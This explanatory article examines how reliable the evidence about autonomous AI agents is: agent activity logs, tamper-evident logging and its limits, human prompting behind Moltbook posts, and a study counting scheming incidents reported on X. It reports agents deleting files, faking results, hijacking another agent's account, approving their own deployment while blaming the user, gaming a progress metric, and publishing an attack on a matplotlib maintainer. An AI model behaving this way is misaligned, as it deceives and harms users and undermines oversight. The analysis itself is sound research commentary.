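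A rule for "governance" produced another 1,340 matches, some in the same sections. In May, his governance total combined routine checks, corrections, new rules, prevented harms and failures such as sending something twice. A rising total could mean that he was being more careful or that the agent was making more mistakes. He warned readers not to treat the total as a rate until he had classified the events. The agent's workspace also held 1,488 files of teaching material in May, but he said he had not yet worked out how many separate guides or slide decks they made up.

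None of this measures time saved, which would require estimating how long each task takes without the agent and subtracting the hours Alzahrani spent prompting, checking and repairing. Measuring quality would require someone to judge the work. Alzahrani accepts both points and concludes that such estimates would require linking the records to individually assessed pieces of work. He could start by choosing fifty of the 1,106 sections at random, finding the work each one refers to, and asking a colleague to grade that work without knowing what the agent had contributed.

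### Two ways to add up the same gaps

Alzahrani estimated how long the agent was active from the gaps between consecutive records. He used two formulas, both with a threshold of 30 minutes. The first adds up the gaps of 30 minutes or less and ignores the longer ones. The second adds up every gap but counts at most 30 minutes of each. Here they are on an invented day with six records:

| Time of record | Gap (minutes) | Long gaps ignored | Long gaps capped |
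|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | – | – | – |
| 9:10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9:25 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 11:25 | 120 | 0 | 30 |
| 11:30 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 14:30 | 180 | 0 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **30** | **90** |

The capped formula gives three times as much activity, entirely because of two periods of silence. On the real data, the first formula gives about 1,679 hours and the capped formula about 2,582, or roughly 6 and 9 hours per recorded day. The 902.5-hour difference comes from 1,805 long gaps, each credited with half an hour. Neither formula is obviously right. The first gives an isolated record no time, while the capped formula adds half an hour whenever the agent falls silent, even if it had finished. The May version used the capped formula for its main estimate, and the December version leads with the lower figure.

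The choice of records affects the estimate even more. For one of his figures, Alzahrani used a restricted set of timestamps, for which the capped formula gives 1,141.5 hours. He reported that these records fall into 1,462 clusters separated by long gaps. Subtracting half an hour for each gap leaves about 411 hours, which is what the first formula would give. Estimates of the agent's active time therefore range from about 411 to 2,582 hours, even with the same 30-minute threshold.

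His cluster counts also suggest that some of the activity was automatic. The number of clusters drops from 1,291 with a 45-minute threshold to 467 with a 60-minute one, so 824 gaps must have lasted between 45 and 60 minutes. His totals imply that those gaps averaged about 58 minutes, which looks very much like a job scheduled every hour. If so, a 60-minute threshold would count the agent as active for many hours when it was only waiting for its next prompt. An agent that did nothing except answer a heartbeat every 29 minutes would count as active 24 hours a day under both formulas.

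### A correlation that depended on duplicates

Alzahrani also examined how output related to reused context, meaning text that the provider had cached from earlier calls. Cached text made up 90.5 percent of the 694.2 million tokens in the strictest set of model calls. The correlation between reuse and output was 0.47 in May and 0.23 over the full period. Squaring these figures shows that reuse accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in output in May and about 5 percent over the full period.

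Even 0.47 was weak evidence that an agent's accumulated context makes it more productive, because long working sessions could increase both reuse and output without one helping the other. Someone who keeps an agent running for months would probably like to believe that the context helps.

The later figure also depended on how he handled duplicates. The harness stores some events in several places, and he removed duplicates by keeping one record per identifier. For 422 identifiers, the records differed in details such as the time, the model or the number of tokens. They might have been updated copies of one call, or different calls that shared an identifier. Keeping one record per identifier gave 620 million tokens for 26 May to 2 December. Counting every distinct combination of details as a separate event gave 1,235 million, and the correlation fell to about zero.

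The 0.23 and near-zero figures aren't quite comparable, because the near-zero figure leaves out the May data, where the correlation was strongest. Measuring the effect of the duplicates would require applying both rules to the same months. Still, the original 0.47 now looks specific to one early month. Preregistering the rule for duplicates would have fixed the choice before anyone knew which result it favoured. Alzahrani hadn't done that, so reporting both results was the next best option.

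### Records that no longer exist

Alzahrani can't fully repeat his own May analysis because he has since deleted some of the raw logs. The analysis used 627 rows of token data. The rows survive, but 391 of them no longer match anything in the remaining logs, so nobody can check them against the calls they describe.

The storage format had also changed. In May his logs were thousands of separate text files, while most of the files in a backup from November were databases. OpenClaw made this change for all its users. According to its documentation, transcripts now go into a database for each agent, and the program no longer accepts the old file paths when it runs. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* warned that users who went back to an older version wouldn't see sessions created since the move. A study that spans such a change has to join two kinds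 of record. If the new format logged each use of a tool as two events instead of one, a count of events would make the agent seem much busier after the change.

Losses like these tend to affect the oldest logs. That is particularly bad for reports about how an agent changed over time, because the later logs have to be compared with the early ones.

Alzahrani disclosed nearly all of these problems himself. He also said that designing, using, correcting and evaluating the system himself created a risk of favourable interpretation. He named two projects he was associated with, one of which had files in his inventory. He documented about $1,961 of spending up to 25 May and admitted that he had no complete accounts for the whole period. The May version proposed an independent audit of a sample of the governance events, which would reassure readers more than any further disclosure.

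### One intervention in the log, more on Discord

Alzahrani lost existing records, whereas in another case from early 2026, many events never reached the main log. The operator, who blogs as Ashita Orbis, ran an agent based on the model Kimi K2.5 and had a second agent, based on Claude Opus, observe it. The observer ran every three hours, read whatever files the first agent had delivered, and wrote a log entry. It did this 69 times between 31 January and 15 February.

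Ashita Orbis' *The Observation System* reports that the program that delivered the files failed almost immediately, and the observer wrote fifteen entries in a row about an empty folder. All of them passed the automatic format checks. The first agent also hadn't been receiving replies on Moltbook, but the observer blamed its failure to build relationships there on poor social abilities. A new checking program later found 155 replies that the agent had missed.

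The observer's log records one human intervention, a repair session of about two hours on 7 February. But the operator had also been messaging the agent on the chat service Discord, which the observer couldn't see. At least once, the agent had started answering every heartbeat with "heartbeat ok", and the operator had to persuade it to go back to work. Someone with only the observer's log would count one intervention in two weeks, though the timing of the agent's activity might have hinted at others.

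The agent's own records didn't show the episode either. The recorded stagnation level was zero for all 119 heartbeats in that period. Ashita Orbis' *The Container That Forgot to Stop*, which continues the story to day 37, explains how this could happen. The agent's rules counted any reply it posted as progress, so the stagnation level stayed at zero even when it posted near-identical messages in the same three discussion threads for 25 heartbeats in a row. As with Alzahrani's hours, the figure was correct under its definition but was a poor measure of what the agent was doing.

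### A chain of hashes

An operator with a complete log still has to convince other people that he hasn't edited it. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, compared this problem to keeping a laboratory notebook. Scientists number the sewn-in pages and leave none blank, which makes later changes hard to hide, and they may have a notary stamp the book regularly. Changing a digital file leaves no such traces.

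The usual remedy starts with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. The harness chains the log entries by computing each entry's hash from its text and the previous entry's hash. The table shows this for three entries about the deleted budget file, using invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

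| Entry | What goes into the hash | Original hash | Hash after an edit to entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator tells the agent to keep budget.csv | A fixed starting value and entry 1 | a31f | 58d0 |
| 2. The agent deletes budget.csv | The hash of entry 1 and entry 2 | 7c09 | b6e7 |
| 3. The agent reports that the folder is tidy | The hash of entry 2 and entry 3 | e452 | 19ac |

Suppose the operator later changes entry 1 so that he seems to have asked for the deletion. Its hash becomes 58d0, which no longer fits the hash stored with entry 2. Anyone who recomputes the chain will notice, but the operator can replace all three hashes with the ones in the last column, and the forged log will then pass every check. He can also remove entry 3 and present the first two as the whole log.

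Both tricks fail if someone else already has the final hash, e452. That hash depends on everything before it, so an outsider who has it can detect any change to the log up to that point. If only the operator has the chain, it proves very little about the operator's honesty.

More elaborate versions don't entirely solve this. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey protected each entry with a secret key, then derived the next key from it and destroyed the old one. A hacker who takes over the machine on day 20 can't forge the entries from day 19, because the keys for them are gone. They acknowledged that no such method protects entries written after the takeover. An amateur operator has controlled the machine since day 1, so they could have kept a copy of every key.

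### Timestamps and deposits

An operator can send the final hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) sets out a standard way of doing this. The service receives only the hash, so the log stays private. Years later, the operator can show the log to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one.

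The timestamp proves that the log existed in exactly this form by that date, but not that the entries are true or that the harness wrote them at the recorded times. If the operator sends a hash every midnight, he can still rewrite that day's entries before sending it. He could also timestamp several versions of the log and later publish the one he likes best. Posting each hash publicly, under his own name and in one sequence, would make that harder.

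Haber and Stornetta also worried about dishonest timestamping services. In one of their designs, each certificate includes information from earlier requests, so the service can't insert a backdated certificate without breaking the later ones. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and printed its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Surety couldn't have rewritten its history without replacing the copies of the newspaper held in libraries.

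If Alzahrani had timestamped hashes of his May logs, he could show that any surviving file was genuine, but he still couldn't match the 391 rows, because a hash can't restore a lost log. To match them, he would have needed to deposit a full copy with somebody else, such as a university archive. A deposit protects against accidental deletion and proves what the log contained on the day the archive received it.

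Haber and Stornetta called this arrangement a "digital safety-deposit box" and listed its drawbacks. The service can read the documents, has to store them, and may lose or damage them. Privacy is an obstacle with agents because their logs often contain passwords and other people's emails. Alzahrani warned that his backup might contain credentials and private project material and said it should stay private. An operator in his position could deposit an encrypted copy and give the key only to an auditor.

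### The provider's copy

The model's provider may also keep a copy of every call, and the operator can't change that copy. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrieved a provider's copies of 708 calls made by coding agents. All of them matched, byte for byte, the researchers' own record, which was kept outside the harness.

For reports about autonomous agents, the model provider's copies of the calls are probably the most useful kind of outside record, because they contain the text sent to the model. If Ashita Orbis' Discord messages reached Kimi, the provider's copies would have included them, but they wouldn't have shown the repairs to the server. If an operator edits a memory file by hand, the new text will appear in the next call without showing who wrote it. An operator who uses two providers or two accounts could also hand over the records of only one.

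A provider sees only what the harness sends, which may be false. Dai and colleagues tested this with a program that changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The record of the model's traffic also contained the false result. A separate record of the processes on the machine revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it included the test program's exit code.

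### Events that never reach the log

All of these methods protect a log only after someone has written it. To test this limit, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness and made the harness falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but comparing the log with the outside record exposed every falsification.

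Even an honest operator's log can have gaps. An unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, failed to log some of the model's tool requests in 19 of 28 runs. When the model requested several tools at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted it for a single request, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The finished logs looked complete, so an operator could publish one unaltered, with a valid hash chain and a timestamp, without knowing that anything was missing.

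Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proved that more cryptography can't fix this. The argument applies to an operator who claims that no human intervened during a run. His log, with its hashes, signatures and timestamps, can be identical whether the claim is true or he sent the agent a message and kept it out of the log. Any rule based only on the log must give the same result in both cases, so a rule that accepts the claim when it is true will also accept it when it is false.

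A single genuine record of an intervention is enough to contradict the claim. Supporting it is much harder, because the operator needs a record that he doesn't write and that would have to include every intervention. Zhao gives the example of an email agent whose signed log contains three messages while the company's mail server has four. Comparing them shows that the log is missing a message, but not whether the agent or a person using the same account sent it.

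Dai and colleagues came fairly close to such a record for software. In one set of tests, they blocked every connection out of the agent's environment except the one that passed through their recorder. They then altered 66 copies of the logs, and their checks caught 64. But the operator runs the recorder, so it protects readers against a faulty or dishonest harness more than against a dishonest operator. A hobbyist could ask someone else to run it, but that person would see only the channels the hobbyist had disclosed. An operator can reasonably make a narrower claim, for example that he sent no messages through a named account between two dates, and support it with the provider's copies.

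## Human prompting behind the agents on Moltbook

Alzahrani's readers knew whose agent they were reading about, but outsiders saw only the posts on Moltbook, the social network where the three Claude agents had accounts. The site opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit, with topic communities, comments and upvotes. Officially only AI agents could post, and the homepage had the line "Humans welcome to observe", according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

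Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents that discussed their own consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos against humanity and seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", as Ning Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion*. Each screenshot was a small report of agent behaviour, but readers usually didn't know who ran the agent or what that person had told it to do.

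### Who could post

The security company Wiz examined the site on 31 January and found that anyone could read and change its whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a loop. People could also post as agents by sending an ordinary web request, because the site didn't check whether an AI had written the text. Until the early hours of 1 February, outsiders could also rewrite other accounts' posts.

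So a genuine screenshot from that weekend didn't prove that an agent had written the post. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed on the site. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people were still getting around the site's agent verification later to run spam campaigns.

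The average of 88 agents per owner is misleading because most registered agents never posted. Li found only 55,932 accounts that had posted or commented in the first two weeks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, all but eight of them to a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But X accounts are easy to create, and 71.1 percent of these had neither a picture nor a description. Li also found that four Moltbook accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments collected up to 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which looks like the work of one script.

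Few operators said what they had asked their agents to do. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), searched X for people who had shared their prompts and found only about four, whose prompts were mostly variations on "go viral" or "be crazy". He also noticed that Eudaemon_0, an agent known for demanding encrypted messaging between agents, was promoting an app that its human user had built. The man whose agent founded the religion Crustafarianism said the agent had done so "while I slept". Alexander doubted this because most agents dropped their projects within hours, while the religion lasted for days. He guessed that the owner had guided the agent or given it a standing prompt to keep working on the religion, but admitted that he had no conclusive evidence.

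### A test based on timing

Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to detect human prompting from the times of the posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, and at first Moltbook's instructions told them to check the site every four hours or more. An agent that posts when it wakes should therefore post at regular intervals, whereas a person can tell it to post at any time. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. Here it is for two invented accounts that each post five times in 16 hours:

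| | Regular account | Irregular account |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (hours) | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| Differences from the mean | 0, 0.5, −0.5, 0 | −3.5, −3.5, −3, 10 |
| Standard deviation | √(0.5 ÷ 4) = 0.35 | √(133.5 ÷ 4) = 5.78 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.35 ÷ 4 = 0.09 | 5.78 ÷ 4 = 1.44 |

Li treated accounts below 0.5 as leaning autonomous, accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear. The data covered 226,938 posts from 27 January to 10 February, but only 9,838 accounts had the minimum of five posts. Of these, 15.3 percent leaned autonomous, 29.9 percent were unclear and 54.8 percent were human-influenced. The human-influenced group is 5,387 accounts, just under a tenth of all accounts in the data.

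The collection of posts can't have been complete, although Li described it that way. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 356,389 posts on 9 February alone that only created units of a cryptocurrency token.

Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral themes and checked its author's score. Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion and talk of consciousness all began with irregular accounts. Hostility to humans began with an account in the unclear range, at 0.88. The accounts that started the other two themes, secret languages and the phrase "my human", couldn't be scored. Li traced none of the six themes to a clearly autonomous account, and so concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

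That result is weaker than it seems, because only 15.3 percent of the scored accounts were in the autonomous group. If the four scored authors had been picked at random, the chance that none of them would be in that group is 0.847⁴, or about 51 percent. Also, the first post to contain a keyword such as "awareness" or "prophet" may not have started the trend.

Li also counted a theme as human-seeded if its share of posts fell by more than half after an outage in early February. Anti-human content qualified this way, falling from 0.43 to 0.06 percent. But internet fads fade even without an outage. Use of "my human" also fell almost fourfold, though Li attributed that phrase to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

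### Unprompted accounts with irregular timing

An agent can easily post at irregular intervals without anyone prompting it. These invented accounts all run on their own:

| How the account posts | Coefficient of variation | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| Checks in every four hours and posts half the time, at random | 0.71 | Unclear |
| Every four hours for five days, then every half hour for five days | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
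| Every four hours, ten times before and ten times after a 44-hour gap | 1.46 | Human-influenced |
| Every half hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., while its owner's laptop is on | 2.35 | Human-influenced |

The second account matters because agents decide at each check-in whether they have anything to post. If an agent posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*) in the long run. The coefficient stays below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three quarters of its check-ins. Skipping check-ins at random can't raise the coefficient above 1.0, but a change of schedule or a long gap can.

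Li's two weeks included both an outage and a change in how often agents were told to check in. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instructions to show that the check-in interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Li mentions removing only intervals shorter than a second, so the gap caused by the outage seems to have stayed in the data. In two shorter periods after the outage, 47.9 and 39.3 percent of accounts looked autonomous, compared with 15.3 percent for the full two weeks. New accounts explain some of that difference, but the gap and the new schedule could explain much of it.

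*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found activity peaked during North American and European business hours and took this as a sign that people were triggering the posts. The laptop example suggests another explanation, since the same peaks would appear if many agents ran on computers that their owners switched off at night.

Zerhoudi and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same statistic. Among the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of their data, 99 had irregular timing, with typical gaps of under four minutes. They saw this as a sign of automation, since scripts tend to work in bursts. Their figures aren't directly comparable with Li's, which left out comments, but irregular timing isn't enough to show that a person was involved.

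Regular timing isn't good evidence of autonomy either. Someone could write a month of posts by hand and have a script publish one every four hours, for a score of 0 (perfectly regular). And if an operator uses the persona file to tell an agent to found a religion and recruit followers, the agent will do so on schedule, and Li's method will count it as autonomous.

### What the shutdown can validate

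Li's main evidence for the method came from the outage. Li reports that Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after the security breach and reset every agent's access key before returning on 3 February. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li took this as confirmation that irregular accounts were the ones people were operating by hand.

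But every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so the order in which the agents returned mainly shows how closely their owners were watching. An owner might check on his agent every hour without telling it what to write.

The outage itself may also have made the accounts that came back within six hours look more irregular, even if nobody had prompted them. These accounts had probably posted before the outage too, so their intervals would include the gap, which can push a perfectly regular agent above 1.0. Many of the accounts in the overall figure first posted after the restart and have no such gap.

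The paper also contradicts itself about the outage. In one passage it describes scheduled agents as needing no reconfiguration and resuming before the human-operated ones, and it presents that too as support for the method. The 36.9 percent doesn't match the 54.8 percent in the main results. The start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart. The site also can't have been completely offline on 2 February, which falls within the outage whichever length is correct, because Li's data include 101 comments posted that day by the four accounts that seemed to share a script.

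Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from Claude Code, and warned readers that errors might remain. The code and derived data are public, so someone could remove the gap and see how many accounts change category.

Li also checked the timing measure against two other signs of human influence, the content of the posts and the owners' profiles on X. The content check looked for features such as promotional language and phrases suggesting that the agent had completed a task. Neither sign was significantly associated with timing, and both associations measured 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

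Li argued that the three signals didn't agree because they capture different kinds of human involvement. That's possible, but we would also expect them not to agree if timing mostly reflected schedules and hosting. The lack of agreement should count against the method, since agreement would presumably have counted in its favour.

This leaves Li's central claim unproven, though it may well be true. Anyone could post in an agent's name, and some owners could make money from attention. But these timings don't show what share of the posts humans prompted.

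### Agents with known instructions

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, avoided much of this uncertainty by running their own agents. They put thirteen on Moltbook for a week, activated each one about every 20 minutes, and varied the persona file, the model or the operating rules. The persona file had the largest effect. The default agent averaged 92 words per post or comment, compared with 9 for an agent instructed to speak rarely and 261 for one instructed to explain things. An agent designed to be contrarian used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent.

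With only one agent per setting, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but a 28-fold difference in length almost certainly isn't. All of these agents ran on a schedule and decided for themselves what to post, but much of their behavior came from a file that Moltbook readers couldn't see.

OpenClaw's default persona file includes the line "You're becoming someone" and encouragement to have opinions. An agent that writes about its identity on Moltbook may be following that file, even if its owner never edited it.

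These thirteen agents would also make a good test of Li's method, because the researchers know that nobody dictated their posts. If many of them scored above 1.0, the threshold would be wrong. A fuller test would add agents whose owners prompted them by hand at recorded times, and have someone classify all the accounts without knowing which were which.

Moltbook's own instructions shaped behaviour too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 63.4 percent of posts were in one community, "general", the only one in the instructions' posting examples. Around 1 March the site told agents not to post just because it had been a while, and daily posts fell by 48 percent. Other instructions changed at the same time, so this one may not account for the whole drop. Still, a habit shared by thousands of agents could easily come from one file they all read.

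Some posts were hostile to humans, but they were rare. Brach and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on the posts from the first 12 days and found that anger was the strongest emotion in only 63, or 0.03 percent. The classifier might not label a calmly worded manifesto as angry, but Li's keyword search also put anti-human content at under half a percent before the outage. People who saw Moltbook through screenshots would have thought such hostility was much more common.

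Researchers disagree about whether the agents influenced each other. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents' later posts became more like their own most upvoted ones. Their posts moved no closer to the upvoted ones than they did when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. But Feng and colleagues reported that agents responded strongly to upvotes. For 71 percent of the 9,214 agents they examined, posts matched the agent's self-description less well after its most popular post than before it.

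The first result is more convincing because it includes a comparison with random votes. Feng and colleagues also found that agents generally drifted from their self-descriptions during their first week, so some decline after any given post was likely. The flood of token posts on 9 February could have added to the decline, since an agent that joined in would suddenly seem to have abandoned its persona.

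Neither study could identify which posts people had written. The first stated that no humans took part in the interactions, although Wiz had shown weeks earlier that they could. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) was more careful, acknowledging that nobody had checked whether the accounts were non-human and limiting its findings to text that looked agent-written.

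## Counting reports of agent misbehaviour posted on X

Screenshots from Moltbook spread quickly on X, as did screenshots of agents that had deleted someone's files or lied about their work. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, thought such posts could be useful evidence if someone collected and filtered enough of them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) counted 698 incidents over five months, and the monthly count rose nearly fivefold from the first month to the last. Their method was partly a response to Summerfield and colleagues, who had criticised scheming research for relying on anecdotes and contrived tests.

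### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. To be included, a post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested either scheming or shock, and have an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The words included "sandbag" but also common ones such as "problem" and "wtf", so most of the posts the search found were irrelevant.

| Step | What did the filtering | Posts left |
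|---|---|---|
| Search | Over 1,000 keywords | 3,391,950 |
| First screening | A fast, cheap language model that kept borderline posts | 183,420 |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6, with a threshold of 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Removing duplicates | Text-matching software, then a review of the larger groups | 698 |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they counted anything "scheming-related", including incidents that involved only misalignment or only concealment. In one incident, an agent that had lost its access to Discord took over another agent's account to keep posting. In another, Claude wrote itself a message approving the deployment of a website, then claimed that the user had written it.

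A post scored 2 if it made a claim without evidence, and 3 or 4 if it had some evidence but an ordinary mistake remained a plausible explanation. To score 5, it needed a screenshot or transcript of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and scheming-related explanations had to be more plausible than ordinary ones. The evidence could be partial or somewhat doubtful, and the behaviour could be minor. Most incidents only just qualified, with 516 scoring 5, 152 scoring 6, 29 scoring 7, one scoring 8 and none scoring 9.

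The last step reduced 112 posts about Summer Yue's deleted emails to a single incident. It worked less well for the coding tool Replit, where five posts became five incidents. The researchers describe one of the five as a later report of the same database deletion, one as a follow-up about the same lost codebase, and one as a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion seems to be the one Fortune covered in July 2025, before the collection period began. A few errors like these wouldn't change the total much.

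### The check on 52 posts

To test the scoring, the researchers had two human experts score 52 posts by the same rules, then compared nine language models' scores with the experts' consensus. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is one minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It squares the gap between two scores, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The two experts reached 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement with their consensus, at 0.77, and was also the most consistent when rescoring the same posts.

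Claude's 0.77 is probably slightly inflated. An average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's, which makes it easier to agree with. The researchers also chose the winning model using the same 52 posts on which they reported its performance.

A bigger limitation is that 52 hand-picked posts can't show how many false alarms Claude raised among 183,420. Only 895 of those posts, fewer than 1 in 200, scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to 1 in 400 of the posts that deserved less, about 460 of the 895 would be false reports. The researchers could estimate the actual number by drawing 100 of the 895 at random and looking for the full story behind each one.

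Some ordinary errors seem to have been counted as incidents. Six of the incidents were deletions by Claude that the researchers had separated by hand, and two of these sound like bugs. In one, a script removed about ten times as many bookmarks as intended. In the other, Claude emptied a Downloads folder because it hadn't checked for symlinks, which are shortcuts to files or folders elsewhere. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also accept that misunderstood instructions might better explain some of the most harmful cases, such as a Google coding tool that wiped a user's whole drive after he asked it to clear a cache. By their own rule, a post with an equally plausible ordinary explanation should score below 5.

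Fakes are harder to catch, because Claude and the human experts saw only the post. The researchers instructed Claude to reject jokes, advertising and roleplay about sentience, to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and to pick the lower of two possible scores. Before giving a 7, it had to check whether a sceptical safety researcher would take the post seriously. It also had to identify experiments, which the researchers then excluded. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, links to shared chatbot conversations can't be doctored. But agents that work outside a chatbot don't produce such links, so people mostly report their misbehaviour on X with screenshots, which anyone can edit. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents and suggested contacting the people who posted them as a further safeguard.

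Many of the examples also depend on what an agent said after its user confronted it. One coding agent said it had faked results "so you'd stop being angry". Like Molty's confession about the airport, this is poor evidence of why the agent did it.

### How reports can rise fivefold

The count rose from 65 incidents between 12 October and 12 November to 319 between 9 February and 12 March. Each period lasts 32 days, and the difference is much too large to be chance. But a significance test can't explain what caused it. The number of reports depends on four things:

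reports = users × incidents per user × chance of noticing × chance of posting

With invented numbers, a fivefold rise could look like this:

| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| People running agents | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Incidents per user | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the user notices | 40% | 50% |
| Chance that the user then posts about it | 10% | 20% |
| **Reports** | **80** | **400** |

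Each user's agent misbehaves as often as before. There are twice as many users, and they have become somewhat better at spotting incidents and twice as likely to post about them.

All three factors probably rose. OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during the study, so more people were running agents. Two stories that alarmed a lot of people, Yue's deleted emails and an agent's attack on a programmer named Scott Shambaugh, broke in the study's last month. Someone who would have ignored a lost folder in October now knew that other people would be interested. The count also uses the date of the post, so a folder lost in December would add to the February total if its owner didn't post about it until then.

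Incidents per user could also have risen without any change in the models. If people let their agents work for more hours or gave them access to more files, each agent would have more chances to do damage.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues used two comparison series to check whether people were simply talking more about AI. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. Incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, so general talk about AI can't account for the whole rise. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts. Incidents grew by about 47 percent a month in the model without the two series, and by about 27 percent a month, calculated from the reported coefficient, when both were included.

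Neither series tracks the number of people running agents. Suppose that 95,000 people only chat with AI and 5,000 run agents. A few months later, 25,000 people run agents and the number who only chat hasn't changed. The total number of AI users has grown 1.2 times, and complaints about AI might grow by about as much. But incidents involving agents would grow fivefold, even if each agent misbehaved as often as before.

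The comparison series also can't rule out a change in what people attach to their posts. Posts with better evidence score higher, so if users learned to include the full terminal output, more posts would reach 5. A better comparison would be screenshots of agents' harmless failures, such as code that won't run, which should increase both as more people use agents and as posting screenshots becomes more common. If reports of deletions and lies increased much faster than those of harmless failures, we would have more reason to suspect that agents were getting worse.

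Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede much of this, writing that wider use of agents or changes in reporting could explain the rise, and that their method can't reliably track how inclined models are to scheme. They are less careful in the abstract, where they describe an increase in "monthly real-world incidents". More incidents probably did happen in February than in October, because more people had agents, but the counts can't show whether a given agent had become more likely to misbehave.

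Satyen Bordoloi, a journalist in Mumbai, made a different criticism in a column for the website Sify. He pointed out that 698 incidents is about 0.4 percent of 183,420 reports, and took this to mean that AI shows no scheming more than 99 percent of the time. But 183,420 is the number of posts that looked worrying, and nobody knows how many times people used AI without posting anything, so the percentage doesn't measure how often AI misbehaves. He was right that a random sample of ordinary chats would be better evidence, but the sample he suggested, 100 users over seven months, is too small. If one user in 1,000 had an incident each month, there would be about an even chance of finding none.

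### A one-in-a-thousand oddity

Even if every post is genuine, the people who post aren't a random sample of operators. Suppose 1,000 people each run an agent, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing a particular oddity. The chance that none of them sees it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. With 5,000 people, it is more than 99 percent. Readers will probably see a post from someone who saw the oddity and nothing from the people who didn't.

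This also weakens the argument that a strange log must show scheming because the innocent explanation is so unlikely. Perhaps only one operator in 1,000 would forget having told the agent to delete a folder. Among many thousands of operators, several will forget, and they will have an astonishing story to tell. Claude judged the posts one at a time, so it could easily have dismissed an innocent explanation as too unlikely, even though a few such coincidences are almost certain among 3.4 million posts. The same applies to a blog post about one remarkable agent that ran for two months.

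### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The one incident that scored 8 is unusually well documented in public. On 10 February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The change replaced one function with a faster one where the account said this was safe, according to the copy saved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*. *First Open Source Contribution*, posted under the name Rathbun (2026), describes a clumsier first attempt, in which a script replaced all 52 uses of the function and broke the build.

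Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) explains that the project requires a human in the loop who can show that they understand the new code. Shambaugh had also written up this task as practice for beginners. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice, which *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) noted at the time. The blog post was about 1,100 words long.

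Press coverage of what happened next wasn't always reliable. Shambaugh found that Ars Technica had attributed quotes to him that he never wrote, and the site admitted that AI had made them up.

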